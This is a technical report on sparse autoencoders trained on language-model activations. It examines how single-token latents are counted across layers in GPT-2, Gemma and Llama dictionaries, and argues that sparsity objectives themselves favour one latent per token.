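# Why sparse dictionaries of language-model activations favour single-token features

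## Background: sparse dictionaries and token latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activity. It rewrites each vector of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that every entry will match one thing the model represents, such as a language, a person or a type of bug in computer code. Many entries seem to, but many others match only a single word in its various spellings. In some published dictionaries, these single-word entries sit mostly in the model's earliest layers. This pattern could reflect the model itself or the way researchers train dictionaries, and distinguishing between these explanations requires some technical tools.

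### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use because studying it takes little compute, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Strings that differ only in case or spacing have separate entries, such as "short" with a space before it and "Short" with a capital, and nothing in the vocabulary links them.

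The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. GPT-2 Small uses 768 numbers per token, and Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, uses 2,304. A stack of layers then works on that vector, 12 layers in GPT-2 Small and 26 in Gemma-2-2B. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one reads it and adds something:

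$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each vocabulary item, and uses them to predict the next token.

Attention is the only way one token can influence the vector at another token's position. Before the first attention block, the residual stream at each position therefore contains information only about the token there and possibly its place in the sequence.

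### Why researchers expect more features than dimensions

A feature is a property that the model represents, for instance that the current word begins with S or that the text is in Korean. Features are hard to find by looking at individual neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

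*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) gives the usual explanation, which combines two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

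Near-perpendicularity has a price. Suppose the active features have strengths $f_i$ and unit-length directions $d_i$, so that $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$. Reading off the strength of feature $k$ with a dot product gives

$$d_k \cdot x = f_k + \sum_{i \neq k} f_i \,(d_i \cdot d_k)$$

The second term is interference from every other feature active at the same moment. It stays small when only a handful are active, but it can swamp $f_k$ when thousands are. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) bases a method on this condition. If the features are sparse, it may be possible to recover them by searching for a set of directions such that a few are enough to rebuild each activation vector. This is called sparse dictionary learning, and it is an old problem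 in signal processing and neuroscience.

### The sparse autoencoder

Even when all the directions are known, working out which features produced a given vector means recovering thousands of strengths from a few hundred numbers, and infinitely many combinations fit. Requiring nearly all the strengths to be zero makes the answer recoverable in principle, but the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues instead used an SAE, which estimates the strengths in a single pass, partly because they wanted to train on billions of examples. They also chose it because a stronger algorithm might find structure that the language model could not itself use, since the model has no such algorithm inside it.

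Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write the standard form as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token position after one layer, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent. Row $i$ of $W_E$, together with a bias, determines when latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_D$ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to how strongly it fires. The row and the column need not match, so a latent can fire on one set of inputs while its decoder direction carries information about something broader.

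Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the reconstruction error. With this loss alone, an SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, prevent this by holding each decoder direction to unit length, as Bricken's team had done. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which has the same effect.

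The loss has no term for meaning or for how the language model later uses $x$. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to train against, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, so researchers optimise fidelity and sparsity as proxies and inspect the latents afterwards.

Papers on sparse dictionaries use the word "feature" inconsistently. Bricken's and Templeton's teams call the hidden units "features". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls the units latents and keeps "feature" for the idealised concept that the model represents, which a latent may not match. The second usage is safer for counting, because the number of latents equals the number of features only if the two correspond one to one.

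### Sparsity and width

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token position. A lower L0 means a sparser code. Gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly because a count changes in whole-number steps and so provides no useful gradient.

The L1 term in the loss above gets round this by penalising the sum of the activations instead of their number, but it also distorts the activations. For a single latent with an ideal activation of $a$, minimising $(a-h)^2 + \lambda h$ gives $h = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent is too weak whenever it fires, and it stays off if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat this weakening, known as shrinkage, as the clearest bias of L1 training.

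Instead of using a sparsity penalty, a top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the $kB$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ positions, so a position that is hard to reconstruct can have more than $k$ active latents.

JumpReLU replaces ReLU and outputs zero unless a latent's input exceeds a learned threshold, in which case it outputs the input unchanged. A sparsity penalty during training keeps most latents' inputs below their thresholds.

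Under all of these schemes, each active latent either adds to the penalty or uses up a slot. An SAE that can reconstruct a vector equally well with one latent or two will therefore do better on its training objective by using one.

Width is the number of latents in the dictionary, which researchers choose. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues went up to about 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of those 34 million latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction still explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Width can overstate how many latents are in use, however. Roughly 65% of the latents in that largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, compared with about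 2% in the team's dictionary of one million.

The researcher also largely sets L0, through $\lambda$ or $k$. Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new method to train SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many of their test scores change with sparsity. Dictionary width and L0 affect which latents appear as well as how many. A wider dictionary often replaces one general latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), and a specific latent can take over the direction of a general feature, so that the general latent fails to fire when the specific one does (feature absorption).

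### A token latent and a semantic latent

Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope, a large family of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One of them, for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, has a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59. When Chanin and colleagues studied how the model spells, they found that latent 1085 of this SAE fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word. They call such latents token-aligned, and other papers call them single-token or token-identity features. This report uses "token latent" for all of these. A pure token latent responds the same way whatever the context, whether the text is about a short film, a short circuit or a trader who is short of a stock, so a list of strings would describe it completely.

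The strongest activations of latent 31164353 in the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues report weaker activations on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Anthropic also reports, in its summary of the work, that the latent fires on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It responds to pictures of the bridge too, although the team trained the dictionary only on text. Unlike a token latent, it cannot be described by a list of strings, because "golden", "gate" and "bridge" are all common words in other settings, and a Greek sentence about the bridge may contain none of them.

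Many latents fall somewhere between representing surface form and meaning. Bricken and colleagues examined one that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This latent responds to many different tokens, but most of its behaviour can be predicted from the characters alone. Classifying it as one kind or the other is partly subjective, so any count of token latents depends on how a study defines them.

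The difference matters to people who use dictionaries to find something specific. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how strongly the activations of the top-ranked candidate "reasoning" latents were concentrated on a few tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the candidates scored above 0.5 on that measure. The highest average, 0.714, came from layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, far from the bottom of the model. Because the paper selected latents by rank, the percentages don't apply to whole dictionaries, but the results suggest that dependence on particular tokens isn't limited to the first few layers.

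### Depth, and what a count of latents can show

Researchers commonly expect a model's early layers to represent spelling and word identity, and its later layers to represent topics, entities and abstract relations. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet partly because they thought it was likely to contain "interesting, abstract features". In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted token latents in public SAEs for six models and offer the counts as evidence for this view. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of the token latents they found are in layer 0, which they consider consistent with that layer encoding token identity before attention moves information between positions. They also report that the decoder directions of token latents resemble the token embeddings less in deeper layers, and they interpret this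 too as a sign of growing abstraction.

Some of this follows from the architecture. A vector that has received nothing from other positions can't represent the topic of a paragraph. But after a few attention blocks, the architecture no longer determines what the residual stream holds, so researchers have to examine the activations. A dictionary seems well suited to this because it is trained without labels, so researchers don't specify in advance which features it should find. They can train one for every layer, sort thousands of latents by kind and compare the proportions. If the share of token latents falls with depth, it is natural to conclude that the model devotes less of its representation to token identity in later layers.

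That conclusion holds only if the dictionary is a fair sample of the model's features, and the early papers already give reasons for caution. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that an SAE trained on activations could in theory learn structure that is present in the training text but plays no part in how the network works. To test this, they removed the Arabic-script latent's contribution and found that the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. The SAE has no access to such downstream effects in training, so this is independent evidence that the latent matters to the model. The test works well for a single latent, but it can't establish that the proportions are right. Every latent in a dictionary could pass, and token latents could still outnumber the rest because that makes the code more economical. Bricken and colleagues also left open whether models are really composed of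 features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a limiting case in which meeting the training objective reveals nothing about the model. An SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each. Real dictionaries stop well short of that, but researchers also train them to reconstruct activations accurately from few latents. A latent for "short" may be in the dictionary because the model treats that word's identity as a unit in its computation, or because a dedicated latent is an efficient way to reconstruct a vector that appears whenever the word does. If the training objective itself favours token latents, it is unclear how much we can learn about the model by counting them.

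## How token latents are counted, and what the counts show by layer

To count token latents, researchers need a detector, which is a rule for classifying latents using measurable quantities. Millions of latents are too many to check by hand, and the definition "fires on one word whatever the context" doesn't specify how narrow the firing must be or which spellings count as the same word. Two detectors can give counts that differ by a factor of ten or more on the same dictionary.

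In July 2026, Cho and colleagues published the largest count so far, covering 3.9 million latents in dictionaries for six models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They took the data from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs with examples of the text on which each latent fires. Other groups trained these dictionaries in different ways, so the counts reflect differences in dictionary training as well as differences between models.

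### Counting by the tokens that fire a latent

The main detector uses the 20 tokens in a latent's stored record that activate it most strongly. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two highest activations, and let $t_i$ be the token in slot $i$, ignoring case and any leading space. The detector computes a gap ratio and a lexical purity:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{k}, \qquad k = 20$$

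A latent counts if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token begins with a space, which Cho and colleagues use as the sign of a complete word. Suppose a latent's highest activation is 10, the next is 6, and 14 of the 20 slots hold some spelling of "short". Its gap is 0.4 and its purity is 0.7, so it passes if the top token is "short" with a space before it. The implementation also groups inflected forms, so "follow", "follows" and "following" count together. Some latents that pass are a little broader than one word, such as the one for "Parks", which also responds to "Recreation".

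In GPT-2 Small, 364 of the 294,912 latents across all twelve layers pass, or 0.12%. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides this count by the 24,576 latents of a single layer.

Without the whole-word rule, the count rises from 364 to 4,227. The rule removes latents for word fragments and for whole words with no space before them, such as those after a bracket. These are also vocabulary items, so a latent that fires on just one of them is still a token latent. The rule also makes little difference to how well the selected latents match Neuronpedia's automatically written explanations of what each latent responds to. The explanation contains the top token for 64% of the latents with the rule and 61% without it. Changing the other thresholds as well gives counts from 148 to 12,847. The published breakdown by layer covers only the 364 latents counted with the rule.

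The gap ratio is an odd test to use here because it can reject pure token latents. The purity formula allows one token to fill many slots, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ may both be activations on that token. A latent that responds equally strongly to every "short" would then have a gap near zero and fail, even though it is perfectly pure. The threshold is also lenient. Cho and colleagues call 0.3 conservative because it is well below 0.77, the 99th percentile of the gap for random activation profiles over 20 tokens, but many random profiles would pass a threshold that low. Most of the filtering must therefore come from the purity and whole-word rules.

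The count also depends on how many tokens are stored for each latent. When the team exported the data again with ten tokens per latent, 164 latents met the same thresholds, down from 364. The team warns that the two exports aren't on a common scale, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from storing fewer tokens.

### Counting by decoder direction

This detector finds almost nothing in the Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries, so Cho and colleagues built another one that uses only weights. For each latent, they compare its decoder direction $d_i$ with the embedding $e_t$ of every token in the vocabulary:

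$$c_{i,t} = \frac{d_i \cdot e_t}{\|d_i\| \, \|e_t\|}$$

The token with the highest cosine becomes the latent's target. The gap formula then uses the two highest cosines instead of the two highest activations. A latent counts as a token latent if its gap is above the 99th percentile for its layer and its highest cosine is above 0.2, unless the target is whitespace or a special token. There is no purity requirement.

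Because a token latent must be above the 99th percentile, at most 1% of a layer's latents can be counted, however many token latents the layer really has. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the maximum is 164. The paper compares eight differently designed dictionaries of this size for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Six had between 150 and 162 token latents (0.92–0.99%), and the paper concludes that prevalence at this depth hardly depends on the activation function. But these counts are all close to the maximum, and could be the same whether 1% or 30% of the latents were really token latents. A dictionary with about 65,000 latents had 654, also almost exactly 1%. The lower results for the Gated and P-Anneal designs are more informative. Only 0.38% and 0.42% of their latents qualified, so most latents in the top percentile must have failed one of the other conditions.

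Below the ceiling, the count depends on how many decoder directions resemble an embedding, not on how many latents fire on only one token. Later layers can re-encode what is already in the residual stream, so a latent deep in the model could fire only on "short" but have a decoder direction quite unlike the embedding of "short". The detector would miss that latent.

Near the output, the detector can also assign a latent the token that the latent promotes instead of the one that activates it. Gemma models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score candidates for the next token, so a late-layer direction that resembles a token's embedding also tends to make the model more likely to predict that token. One example in the paper is latent 2521 in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. The detector assigns it the token "al", but its explanation on Neuronpedia is "the word et". The latent seems to fire on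 "et" and promote "al", as in "et al.", so it may well be a token latent for "et" rather than "al".

The gap condition may also favour tokens whose embeddings have no close neighbours. If "short" and "Short" have similar embeddings, a latent for both will have a high cosine with each, and the gap between the two cosines will be small. A programming term like "createElement" probably has fewer close neighbours. This could help explain why code and mathematics tokens account for 183 of the 474 pairs that Cho and colleagues matched between two dictionary families on Gemma-2-2B.

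### Where each dictionary reads the residual stream

"Layer 0" refers to different places in different sets of dictionaries. According to Neuronpedia, the layer-0 dictionary in the GPT-2 set reads the residual stream before the first block. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reads it after each block's MLP and numbers the first block as layer 0. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, also reads the stream after each block. The layer-1 dictionary for GPT-2 therefore corresponds to the layer-0 dictionaries in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

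The best-known figure comes from Cho and colleagues, who report that 91% of the token latents in GPT-2 Small (331 of 364) are in layer 0. The input to the layer 0 latents is the token's embedding plus a vector for its position, so token identity and position are all that the dictionary could represent. Cho and colleagues take the concentration as evidence that layer 0 encodes token identity. The activations read at this point do encode it, but the architecture guarantees this, and the same would be true of an untrained GPT-2.

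Knowing where the activations are read also makes two of the paper's supporting results less surprising. The decoder directions of GPT-2's token latents have an average cosine of 0.67 with their tokens' embeddings, but most of these latents belong to a dictionary trained only to reconstruct embeddings. The paper also reports a sharp change between layers 0 and 1, where 86.8% of the layer-0 latents have no close match in layer 1. This compares the raw embeddings with the output of a complete transformer block.

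The activation-based detector leaves out many token-dependent latents in layer 0 of GPT-2. The input there carries no context, so every latent can depend only on the token and its position, yet just 331 of 24,576 pass. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), the post that released these dictionaries, reports that 20% of the layer-0 latents are dead. Many of the live ones must respond to groups of tokens, since the dictionary has fewer latents than GPT-2 has vocabulary items. A low count in a deeper layer is therefore weak evidence that latents there have stopped depending on particular tokens.

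Leaving out layer 0, GPT-2 has 33 token latents across eleven layers. Layer 1 has 17, layer 2 has four, layer 3 has three, and no later layer has more than two. The counts decline, but they are tiny. The layer-2 count is also hard to reconcile with Bloom's description of a "fairly typical" latent in that layer, which fires on "c" where the tokenizer has split a word beginning with that letter. If such latents are typical, there should be many more than four.

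Sparsity also changes with depth in this set. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient for every layer, although the residual stream's vectors get longer as the model adds to them. If one layer's vectors are $c$ times as long as another's, the same proportional error makes the reconstruction loss $c^2$ times as large, but proportionally scaled activations make the L1 penalty only $c$ times as large. The penalty is therefore weaker by a factor of $c$ relative to the reconstruction loss. The average number of active latents rises from about 12 in layer 0 to 71 in layer 9. If sparser codes contain more token latents, early layers will have more of them for that reason alone. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope avoid this effect of vector length by rescaling activations to a standard size before training.

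### Layer profiles under one detector

The paper's main layer table uses the activation-based detector for GPT-2 and decoder alignment for the Gemma models, so GPT-2's steep decline and Gemma's flatter profile are not comparable. The table below converts the published counts into shares of each layer's latents. "BatchTopK" refers to dictionaries that members of the research community trained on the same Gemma models.

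| Model and dictionaries | Detector | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Last layer covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Activations | 1.35% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | Decoder | 0.50% | 0.95% | 0.82% | 0.63% | 0.62% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | Decoder | 0.79% | 0.20% | 0.91% | 0.74% | 0.51% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | Decoder | 0.46% | 0.64% | 0.92% | 0.79% | 0.86% |
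| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | Decoder | 0.54% | 0.36% | 0.87% | 0.90% | 0.73% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | Decoder | 0.72% | 0.27% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | Decoder | 0.85% | 1.00% | 0.76% | 0.09% | <0.01% |

The two rows for Gemma-3-1B are the most useful comparison, because the model and the detector are the same and only the dictionaries differ. In layer 5, the Gemma Scope share is about eleven times the BatchTopK share. Under Gemma Scope, the share stays fairly high from layer 5 onwards, whereas under BatchTopK it drops sharply after layer 0, stays low for several layers and climbs again near the output. Taken separately, the two rows would support contradictory conclusions about where Gemma-3-1B represents words. The way the share changes across layers therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model. The dictionaries differ in width, training recipe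 and activation function, so the comparison can't identify which of these is responsible.

Of these counts, Llama Scope's are the best evidence that token latents are concentrated in early layers. Decoder alignment finds 2,872 token latents across Llama Scope's 32 layers, about 60% of them in the first six. Unlike GPT-2's layer 0, these layers all come after at least one transformer block. The ceiling can't have created this concentration, but it may hide part of it, because layer 1 has 328 token latents, the most the rule allows.

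The fall after layer 5 is harder to interpret. By layer 10 only 28 latents qualify, and in the last layer only one. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices for embedding tokens and scoring predictions, and the detector compares decoder directions only with the embeddings. A late-layer latent that depends on a single token would probably fail this test if its decoder direction pointed towards the model's next prediction. The decline may reflect fewer token latents, a change in how the model encodes tokens, or both. Cho and colleagues checked that each of the 2,872 latents fires on its target token at least once in 4,096 text sequences, but this does not show whether the latents also fire on other tokens.

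For Gemma-2-9B, the number of decoder-aligned latents falls from 157 in layer 4 to 42 in layers 25 and 26, then rises to 141 in the last layer. Latents that promote a token could account for some of this rise, because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The individual counts are also somewhat noisy. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the paper gives 158 token latents in its comparison of dictionary designs and 129 in its breakdown by layer, although both counts are for the same dictionary family and width.

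### The 46-fold difference between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Using activation-based detection, Cho and colleagues report that token latents are 46 times as common in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as in the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. This ratio appears to rest on very few latents. The paper divides the number of token latents by the width of one layer, so its prevalence of 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B is about 23 latents. A rate 46 times lower in Llama Scope, whose layers have 32,768 latents each, would be a single latent, and a second latent would halve the ratio to 23.

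*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier version of the work presented as an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, analysed 3.5 million latents in five models and reported the 46-fold difference as a comparison of layer 0. That doesn't fit the later paper, which gives a layer-0 prevalence of 0.01% for Gemma-2-9B. This is one or two latents, and a forty-sixth of that is less than one.

Most of the difference disappears when token latents are counted by decoder alignment. Llama Scope has 2,872 token latents, or 0.27% of its total, and Gemma-2-9B has 3,759, or 0.55%, about twice the share. The true ratio could be larger because the ceiling compresses differences, but these results don't support a difference near 46 times. The paper treats that figure as a rough bound and bases its main claims on comparisons within a single model.

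It isn't clear why activation-based detection fails on Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to a step that He and colleagues take after training, replacing the top-k rule with a fixed threshold. The threshold is set so that $k$ latents fire on average, and activations above it keep their values. Another step multiplies all of a latent's activations by one constant, which cancels out of the gap ratio. Neither step should have much effect on the ratio between a latent's two highest activations, yet the highest gap in Llama Scope is 0.17, compared with 0.76 in Gemma Scope. Perhaps Llama Scope's token latents respond with similar strength each time their token appears, which would make them fail the gap test.

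The choice of detector also affects the paper's claim that token latents become rarer as models grow. In layer 0, the reported prevalence falls from 1.35% in GPT-2 Small to 0.50% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.01% in Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma-2-2B figure matches the 82 latents found by the decoder-alignment detector. The same detector finds 76 in layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B, or 0.46%, so by this measure there is almost no decline between the two Gemma models. The GPT-2 Small figure comes from the bare embeddings.

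### Token dependence in middle and late layers

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, published in January 2026, measures something broader than either of these detectors. Instead of classifying latents as single-token or not, it calculates how much of a latent's activation falls on a small set of tokens. With $f_i(p)$ as the activation of latent $i$ at text position $p$, and $T_i$ as the 30 tokens on which its average activation is highest, the token concentration is

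$$\text{concentration}_i = \frac{\sum_{p \,:\, \text{token}(p) \in T_i} f_i(p)}{\sum_p f_i(p)}$$

A latent that fires only on "wait" scores 1, and so does one that fires equally on 30 different connecting words. A high score therefore shows that a latent depends on a short list of tokens, but not necessarily on just one. The measure can also miss token dependence, because a rare token with one strong activation can push a common token out of the top 30 even though the common token contributes more to the total.

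Concentration depends only on what activates a latent, so its decoder direction can't distort the result. In Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, average concentration is lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. This fits the usual expectation that early layers deal more with words, but concentration doesn't decline steadily through the model. Some of the late-layer dependence on tokens seems to be real and not just a product of matching decoder directions to embeddings.

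The study found that 30–78% of latents had a concentration above 0.5, but it examined only 100 latents for each combination of model, layer and dataset, from layers 17 to 27. It chose the latents whose peak activations differed most, in standard deviations, between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. This probably favours latents tied to particular words, since the two kinds of text differ in vocabulary as well as in reasoning. The method also uses each latent's highest activation in a passage, so one use of a word like "wait" is enough to make the passage count. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the counts of Cho and colleagues, which cover every latent in a dictionary.

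The choice of text also has a large effect. Using the same dictionary for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 30% of the selected latents passed 0.5 when the reasoning text was a set of hard mathematics problems, and 73% did when it came from a general question-and-answer dataset.

The study also tested token dependence by inserting a few of the tokens most associated with a latent into text that contained no reasoning. In the main experiments, 45–90% of the selected latents became significantly more active. The strength of the effect varied by model. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, 63 of the 100 latents selected with the mathematics problems responded strongly, whereas in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B only two did. The dictionaries also differ. The one for Gemma-3-4B-Instruct belongs to Gemma Scope 2, a later release that, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026),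 covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. So this result, like the layer profiles, doesn't show how much of the token dependence comes from the model and how much from the dictionary.

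## Why a sparse code favours one latent per token

The layer counts reflect both the model and the dictionary. The dictionary's influence is easier to study alone, because we can calculate the training loss for a given code and vector. That loss favours one latent for a whole token over several latents for the token's properties, even when the model represents those properties separately.

### The L1 cost of an exact reconstruction

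Suppose an SAE with unit-length decoder directions reconstructs a vector $x$ exactly, so that $x = \sum_i h_i d_i$ with every $h_i \geq 0$. (The decoder bias only shifts the origin, so this leaves it out.) By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together:

$$\|x\| = \Big\|\sum_i h_i d_i\Big\| \leq \sum_i h_i \|d_i\| = \sum_i h_i = \|h\|_1$$

The L1 penalty is therefore at least the length of $x$, however large the dictionary is. A single latent that points along $x$ and fires with strength $\|x\|$ reaches this minimum. Two active latents with different directions always give a larger penalty.

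Suppose a model represents the token "short" with four features: it begins with S, is an adjective, concerns size, and is common. Each feature has strength 1, and their directions $f_1, \dots, f_4$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is then $x = f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4$, which has length 2. A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs $x$ with four latents at strength 1, for an L0 of 4 and an L1 of 4. A dictionary with a token latent in the direction $(f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4)/2$ needs only that latent, at strength 2, for an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 2. Both reconstruct $x$ perfectly, so a sparsity penalty favours the token latent, even though the four-latent code is by construction the correct description of how the model represents the token.

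In real training, the L1 penalty also reduces the activation of every active latent by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the four feature latents fire at 0.9 each and leave a squared error of 0.04, for a total loss of 0.76. The token latent fires at 1.9 and leaves a squared error of 0.01, for a total loss of 0.39, so it has both a lower reconstruction error and a lower L1 penalty.

How much a token latent reduces the L1 penalty depends on the mixture of features it replaces. For $n$ perpendicular features of strength 1, the penalty falls from $n$ to $\sqrt{n}$. If one feature dominates, with strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the penalty falls only from 13 to about 10.1. The reduction is also smaller when feature directions overlap. In the "short" example, a cosine of 0.1 between each pair of features would lengthen $x$ from 2 to about 2.3.

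Till (2024) made the same argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* for any features that often occur together, not only tokens. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe a latent that looks like a combination of such features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, and it broke a latent for "Einstein" down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

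Tokens are unusually good candidates for merging several features into one latent. Till points out that one latent can replace a combination of features only if they occur in roughly fixed proportions. Otherwise, the SAE needs several latents to cover the different mixtures. A token's embedding is the same vector every time, so the proportions of its features never vary.

Correcting the shrinkage doesn't remove the saving. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE uses one set of activations to decide which latents are on and another to set their strengths, and it penalises only the first set. But an extra loss term requires the first set to reconstruct $x$ through a copy of the same unit-length decoder, so the triangle inequality applies to it as before. The argument therefore doesn't explain the low share of token latents that Cho and colleagues found in a Gated dictionary for Gemma-2-2B.

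### Top-k and L0 penalties

A top-k SAE has no penalty on the size of activations, so only the number of active latents matters. With $k = 2$, two feature latents leave a squared error of 2 on "short", and the token latent leaves none. With $k = 4$, both codes are exact, and the token latent has an advantage only if the vector contains something besides the four features, as it nearly always does after the first few layers. The token latent uses one slot instead of four, so the other three can go to features of the context or, under BatchTopK, to other positions in the batch. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a general form of this tendency, in which an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features because that improves reconstruction.

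A direct L0 penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent, so "short" incurs it four times with feature latents and once with a token latent. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the encoders for all three schemes from the same form of loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda R(h)$, where $R$ is the sparsity term. Zhu et al. start with every activation at zero and take one step of the proximal gradient method, a standard algorithm for losses that include a non-smooth penalty. The step produces a ReLU encoder if $R$ is the L1 norm, a top-k encoder if $R$ caps the number of active latents, and a JumpReLU encoder with threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ if $R$ is L0.

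The threshold also favours the token latent. If each encoder row equals its decoder direction, "short" gives each feature latent an input of 1 and the token latent an input of 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore keeps all the feature latents off, so they reconstruct nothing, while the token latent still reconstructs the vector perfectly.

Zhu and colleagues also propose an SAE whose latents can be negative as well as positive, so that one latent can cover both "man" and "woman". The inequality above still holds for negative activations if the sum uses absolute values, so this change wouldn't remove the saving either.

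### A lookup table for the embeddings

Before the first attention block, a model with $V$ vocabulary items has only $V$ distinct token vectors. A dictionary with $V$ latents can store them all. Latent $t$ has the decoder direction $e_t / \|e_t\|$ and fires only on token $t$, with strength $\|e_t\|$. The reconstruction error is zero, L0 is 1, and no exact reconstruction can have a lower L1 penalty.

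This dictionary is a lookup table, and it works for any $V$ vectors, including random ones. If the embeddings were sums of a few hundred tidy features, the lookup table would still have a lower loss than a dictionary of those features. Token latents in such a dictionary would therefore be no evidence about how the embeddings are organised. (GPT-2 complicates this slightly by adding a position vector to each embedding. Training sequences of 128 tokens then give about 6.4 million distinct vectors, but separate latents for position could cover the difference at an L0 of about 2.)

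*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, for L1 training with unit-length decoder directions and unlimited width, a dictionary with one latent per datapoint is a global optimum. Fewer latents can also reach the optimum, because datapoints on the same ray from the decoder bias can share one, and datapoints very close to the bias need none. For example, data that varies along a single line needs at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions.

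Two learned embeddings are unlikely to point in exactly the same direction, so the optimal sparse code would give even "short" and "Short" separate latents. The token latents that researchers find fire on several spellings of a word, so they already depart from this optimum.

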